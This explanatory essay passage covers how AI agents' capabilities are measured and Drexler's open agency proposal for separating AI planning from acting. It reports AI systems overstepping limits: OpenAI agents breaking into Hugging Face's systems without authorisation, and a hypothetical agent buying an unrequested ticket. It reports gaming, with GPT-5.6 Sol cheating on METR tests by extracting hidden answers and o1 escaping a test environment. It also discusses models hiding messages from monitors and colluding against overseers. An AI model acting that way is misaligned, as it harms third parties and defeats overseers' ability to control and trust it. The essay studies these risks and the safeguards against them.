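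Cotra, who works at METR, explains why. The set contains few very long tasks, and the times humans take on them are more often estimated than measured. A strong model also solves nearly everything in the set, so the 50% point of its curve lies where there are hardly any tasks to locate it, and one more success or failure can move it by hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that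 required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

Success rates on real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 edition, estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. In October, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The type of task mattered as much as the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

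In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon on METR's tasks at four hours. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes from data that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. He argues that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate what agents can do in practice by a factor of 33 to 41.

That factor is less certain than the direction of the difference. It comes from comparing the companies' data with an extrapolation from a general capability index, not with horizons that METR measured, and the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. The human times also differ, because METR's testers were new to the code while a company's researchers know it well. Naam reports that this alone could account for up to a factor of ten. Even so, an agent that does well on clear, automatically scored tasks can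 evidently do much worse on ordinary assignments of the same length. A designer deciding how much work to delegate at once should therefore measure the agent's success on their own organisation's tasks.

### Plans that work but exceed what anyone authorised

All these measures treat success as good, but an agent can reach its goal by doing something that nobody allowed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. In August, METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour.

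This does not show up in a success rate, which depends only on the result. Validity, as the first section defined it, does not cover permission either. A PDDL task can rule out a forbidden action by omitting it from the set A, but an agent with a command line and a network connection can do far more than its user had in mind.

In the train errand, the user asked only for the search and the calendar entry. Suppose the agent finds the right fare and adds the train to the calendar, but also buys the ticket. A program that checks only the calendar would count this as a success. If the agent did the same in all eight attempts, its pass^8 would be 100%, and repetition would make it look more trustworthy.

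τ-bench compares the whole database with its expected state, so an unrequested refund counts as a failure. But if the agent skips the identity check and then makes the correct refund, the final database can still match. Rabanser and colleagues therefore had a language model examine the full record of each conversation for problems such as skipped identity checks and unauthorised changes.

Models can also raise their measured success rate by breaking the rules. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on which runs METR identified as cheating and how it scored them, so a single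 number could not measure both what the model could do and whether it followed the rules.

Measuring violations separately is the obvious improvement, but an average can hide the worst ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of violations)

An agent that causes the most severe harm in 1% of its runs and follows every rule in the rest would score 0.99 on safety. The paper therefore leaves safety out of its overall reliability score and recommends treating it as a hard constraint.

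Rare violations are also hard to observe. If an agent exceeds its authority once in 1,000 runs, a test that runs 26 tasks five times each, for 130 runs in total, has only a 12% chance of catching even one violation. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 runs. A rule in the harness that blocks purchases without the user's approval works the first time the agent attempts one, but only if someone anticipated the need for the rule and wrote it.

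## The open agency model: a proposal to separate planning from acting

In February 2023, Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* proposed a more general safeguard than a rule against unapproved purchases, which stops only purchases. One system would write plans but have no means of carrying them out, people would choose a plan, and agents with narrow tasks, deadlines and budgets would carry it out. Drexler had in mind AI systems much more capable than those of 2023. His post argues for a design and reports no working system or experiment.

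### Four points of contrast

Drexler compares two pictures of advanced AI. A *unitary agent* is a single system that holds a goal, plans and acts. An *open agency* divides that work among people and many AI systems.

| | Unitary agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Inside the agent, and by default they include gaining power | People give them to several generative models as prompts |
| Plans | Inside the agent, possibly unreadable and in effect secret | Models write many, and independent evaluations help people select one |
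| Actions | The agent performs them, possibly against opposition | Different agents, each with its own task, take small steps |
| Control | People face a powerful and possibly deceptive agent | Independent monitoring leads to revised plans |

The first row depends on people asking generative models for many outputs and throwing most of them away, so a plan is only a document until somebody adopts it. Drexler adds that a plan has to be readable at least as instructions, because other systems must act on it. People can reject a plan because its explanation is poor.

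Some of the contrast is unfair to single agents. One commenter on the post argued that a designer could also give a single agent a budget and a deadline, and that a person could approve its actions. The commenter expected single agents to write out their plans too, as many now do. The open agency model still differs in that a planner with a bad aim can't act on it directly.

Drexler accepts single agents for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or board games. He recommends an open agency for projects that combine many skills over long periods, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He sees the same pattern in travel planning, where the only action is making the reservation. In the train errand, the agent that writes the calendar entry would have no access to a payment system.

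### Building a factory

Drexler names the factory as an example but doesn't develop it, so the details here are invented. A company wants a plant that makes 50,000 bicycle batteries a year, built within two years for at most €80 million. It gives several models these requirements in writing, along with drawings of an existing plant, and they produce 40 plans.

Software removes the plans that exceed the budget. Separate models then act as critics. One estimates costs from past projects, another checks flood maps and building rules, and another looks for harms the plans don't mention. The company's managers read the three remaining plans alongside the critics' reports, ask for a smaller warehouse in one, and choose that plan, which puts the factory beside a canal.

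The managers authorise a ground survey and an option to buy the land, not the whole factory, and allow €200,000 and six weeks for both. One agent hires the surveyor and another negotiates the option, but neither can buy the land. A monitoring system gets the survey from the surveyor and the payment records from the bank, so it doesn't depend on the agents' reports.

The survey finds soft ground, which would add €6 million to the cost of the foundations. The planning models receive this result in a new prompt and revise their plans. A site further inland is now cheaper, and the managers switch to it. Their first choice was wrong, but it cost only a quarter of 1% of the budget. Drexler's design relies on this kind of *fault tolerance*, which lets a planner make serious mistakes as long as each step risks little. Some later steps, such as pouring the concrete, can't be made small or cheap to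 undo, so they need much more checking beforehand.

### How much influence a choice gives

Another commenter doubted that selecting a plan gives people much influence over it. Choosing one of N plans conveys at most log₂N bits of information about what the chooser wants, or about 5 bits for the factory's 40 plans. Even choosing among four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, while a detailed plan contains thousands, so nearly everything in the chosen plan comes from the model.

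The commenter suggested repeated feedback instead. Drexler's cycle already allows for it, since people can revise the plan after each step. A written request also conveys much more than a choice. The managers probably influenced the factory more by asking for a smaller warehouse than by picking one of three plans. An interface that offers only "approve" or "reject" would remove most of that influence.

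### Roles filled by capable models

Drexler's open agency model describes roles and relationships, and the same very capable AI model could fill several of the roles. It could write the factory plans, criticise them and manage the construction, under a different prompt each time. Drexler warns against reading the proposal as a way to get by with weak models that each do one small job, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence".

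In March 2023, Drexler developed this idea in *Role Architectures*. He argues that even if one model can do everything, dividing the work into roles takes little effort, because the same model can help design the roles and then fill them. Similar roles may need only different prompts, and a second opinion requires computing time instead of a salary. He also responds to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple machine-learning systems have repeatedly beaten elaborate ones. In his view, that lesson concerns how to build a model, and a universal model can still be given different prompts for different roles.

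Drexler recommends giving each role *episodic* tasks. The model starts every task from the same state, with designated inputs and a limited set of actions, and keeps no memory afterwards. Writing a ten-year plan can be an episodic task that takes a few minutes. If a project needs lasting memory, he wants it in a form people can audit. A model with a fixed role should be easier to make safe than a public chatbot, because the chatbot has to behave well whatever users type.

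Using one model for every role is riskier than this argument implies. Suppose each of three critics misses 10% of dangerous flaws. A flaw gets past all three 0.1% of the time if their misses are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they are copies of one model that tend to miss the same flaws. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics, but different prompts alone may not produce them. In the test by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a critic that shared the agent's model and history did not help.

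### Does the planner have goals of its own?

In *Role Architectures* (2023), Drexler argues that language models can serve as planners without having goals, because their initial training rewards accurate predictions of the next token, not preferences for one state of the world over another. He makes two exceptions. A model can readily act like a person or fictional machine with goals, because its training text is full of them. Training on human ratings of the model's answers, a form of reinforcement learning, could also create strong preferences in the model itself.

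The second exception matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models and agents. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, Drexler responds that developers specify the reward from outside, and that it changes the model's parameters without becoming something the model tries to accumulate. For example, training a system to win a game does not train it to want to play. He grants that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour, even self-preservation, but attributes this to particular design choices that developers can change. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry similarly distinguishes the fixed drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, context-dependent targets of digital systems.

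*Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view. It argues that training for effectiveness tends to make AI systems more driven, whatever their developers intend. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* links such behaviour to long tasks in particular. It accepts that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or harness supplies them, and that a system can plan something it doesn't want. The dispute is over whether a system can complete long, difficult tasks without wanting anything.

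An open agency can tolerate a planner that works persistently on whatever task is in its prompt. The danger is a planner that pursues the same aim across prompts, because all 40 factory plans might then serve that aim, and the managers would only be choosing among different ways to advance it.

Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce a mild form of this. If the reward depends on evaluators approving a plan, the planner may learn to write plans that look good to them, whether or not the plans work. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol frequently exploited faults in METR's tests, which may reflect a similar tendency to pursue a high score. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Joe Carlsmith agrees that inaccurate rewards can teach a model bad motives. But he considers it an open question which flaws in training lead to which behaviour, and a model that learns to cheat won't necessarily try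 to seize power.

Researchers could look for a persistent aim by comparing a model's plans for unrelated goals. If its plans for a factory, a drug trial and a telephone network all gave the planning model more computing power than the work required, that would be a warning sign. Not finding such a pattern would be weaker evidence that the model is safe because, as Carlsmith explains, a model that hides its aims tries to behave like a safe one during tests.

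Even a planner with no aim of its own may recommend giving itself more control. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the AI is itself one of the resources available for reaching a goal, and an unusually effective one, so the best plan may well use it. For the factory, the cheapest plan might put the planning model in charge of construction. Because the proposal would be in writing, a critic could flag this, but the managers might still accept it to save money.

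### Goals that belong to the whole system

An open agency as a whole does pursue a goal, which is to build the factory. Commenters on Drexler's post worried about goals that nobody chose. One compared the design to companies and political regimes, whose goals can be very hard to change even when no single member defends them. Another expected strong pressure within the system to obtain larger budgets.

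Selection could produce that pressure without any model intending it. Suppose the company funds 30% of plans with honest cost estimates and 50% of plans that understate their costs. It stops using a planning model when an audit exposes an understatement. If audits expose a fraction c of the funded understatements, a planner that understates its costs gets funded without exposure at a rate of

0.5 × (1 − c)

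This is below the honest planner's 30% only if c is greater than 40%. With weaker audits, the company gradually accumulates planners that underestimate costs. Another commenter argued that selection favours honesty, because the system logs every output and people stop using a model they catch deceiving them, but this works only if they catch it often enough.

Drexler recognised this pressure too. In *Role Architectures*, he compares AI systems to domesticated species, which can be harmful, like tobacco, as well as useful, like corn. *The Resource Frame* treats systems that evolve to please people, with catastrophic results, as a greater concern than machines that compete to survive.

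The parts could also cooperate against the people in charge. Carlsmith describes models that hide messages in ordinary text or shared memory, or that coordinate without messages by working out how the others will reason. One safeguard is to use models that can't plot this way. Another is to paraphrase the messages between models, which may destroy a hidden code. A third is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

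A commenter on *Role Architectures* expected models to use hidden codes more often with further training. Drexler replied that it is acceptable for models to use unreadable messages while developing a plan, provided that the plan specifies concrete actions and its explanation stands up to scrutiny. But every action in a plan can be clear even when the plan's overall purpose is not. For instance, an order for industrial solvent looks the same whether or not the factory needs it.

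### Speed and cost

The objection about speed comes from an argument over *tool AI*. Holden Karnofsky proposed that an AI system should calculate the best action, display it, and leave people to act. Google Maps does this with routes. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such tools will lose out to agents for two reasons.

The economic reason is that people become the slowest part of the process. If they account for a fraction f of the total time and everything else becomes s times as fast, *Amdahl's law* gives the overall speed-up as

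1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

The speedup can never exceed 1/f, where f is the fraction of the time that people account for. If people account for half the time in a trading system, no improvement to the rest can more than double its speed. For the factory, suppose the managers spend 20 days of a two-year project making choices. Removing them would save less than 3% of the time. But if AI made the rest of the work ten times as fast, the project would take 91 days and the managers would account for 22% of it, so the incentive to remove them grows as the AI improves.

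People may also get worse at checking. In chess played by teams of humans and computers, the humans at first improved the results by choosing among the computer's moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

The other reason is that an agent should learn better than a system that only answers questions, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think. Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can always decline to act. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent can learn when acting doesn't help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues similarly proved that online agents can match offline planners, but the agents in their experiment did worse.

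The argument about intelligence is weaker against an open agency than against tool AI, because an open agency includes agents that act. They can run experiments within their tasks, and the planners receive the results. The argument about speed applies directly to the human choice between plans. Drexler wrote that merging planning, management and auditing would have serious drawbacks and would only seem to make the system simpler, but he gave no measurements.

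Carlsmith expects open agency to eventually carry a significant "tax", since an AI system may work faster or more cheaply without having to reason in a form people can read. He thinks the tax may be worth accepting at least sometimes. Customers may want systems they can inspect and steer, and even occasional work from an expensive but trustworthy system could help with safety research. A commenter on Drexler's post guessed that the design would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware to run and would suit users who are accountable for the consequences.

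People can also check the work without delaying it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith describes a fully automated research process that continues while people evaluate its output and intervene only if they find a problem. This removes most of the delay, but it suits drafting a design better than buying land, where intervention could come too late.

*The Resource Frame* argues that Drexler's side has the easier case to make. The claim that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous fails if even one design stays under control. This doesn't answer Gwern, whose claim is about which systems people will choose to use, because they could still choose a faster design over a safe one.

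### What developers separate in 2026

Developers have adopted some of these separations, mostly to improve results or security.

| Separation | Where it is in use | Where one model does both |
|---|---|---|
| Goal from outside the planner | Nearly all agents, as text in the prompt | Orchestrators that write goals for subagents |
| Choice among several plans | Mostly experiments, such as Tree of Thoughts | Most agents, which write one plan or none |
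| Planner apart from executor | CaMeL, Cursor's coding system, Google DeepMind's robots | Codex and similar coding agents |
| Critic apart from planner | LLM-Modulo, Anthropic's evaluator, Cognition's review agent | Self-critique; a reasoning model's own checks |
| Limited authority for each action | CaMeL's policies | Agents with a command line and broad access |

Giving goals as prompts has become standard, and separate critics are fairly common. Human choice between competing plans, which *Role Architectures* makes central, is the least developed part of the proposal. For example, programmers who use coding agents review a finished set of changes more often than they choose among several designs beforehand.

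Systems differ most in how far they separate planner from executor. CaMeL keeps the two strictly apart, whereas in Codex one model can write the plan, run the commands and revise the plan. *The Resource Frame* cites the growing use of systems made from many models as a sign that AI suits Drexler's design. But such systems can combine the roles he wanted to separate, since each subagent may plan and act on its own.

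Stronger models may encourage further merging. Rajasekaran removed parts of Anthropic's coding harness once a newer model did as well without them. That test makes sense for parts that compensate for a model's weaknesses, but it would be a poor way to judge a safeguard such as CaMeL, because CaMeL makes ordinary tasks harder and a benchmark may not contain the attacks it guards against.
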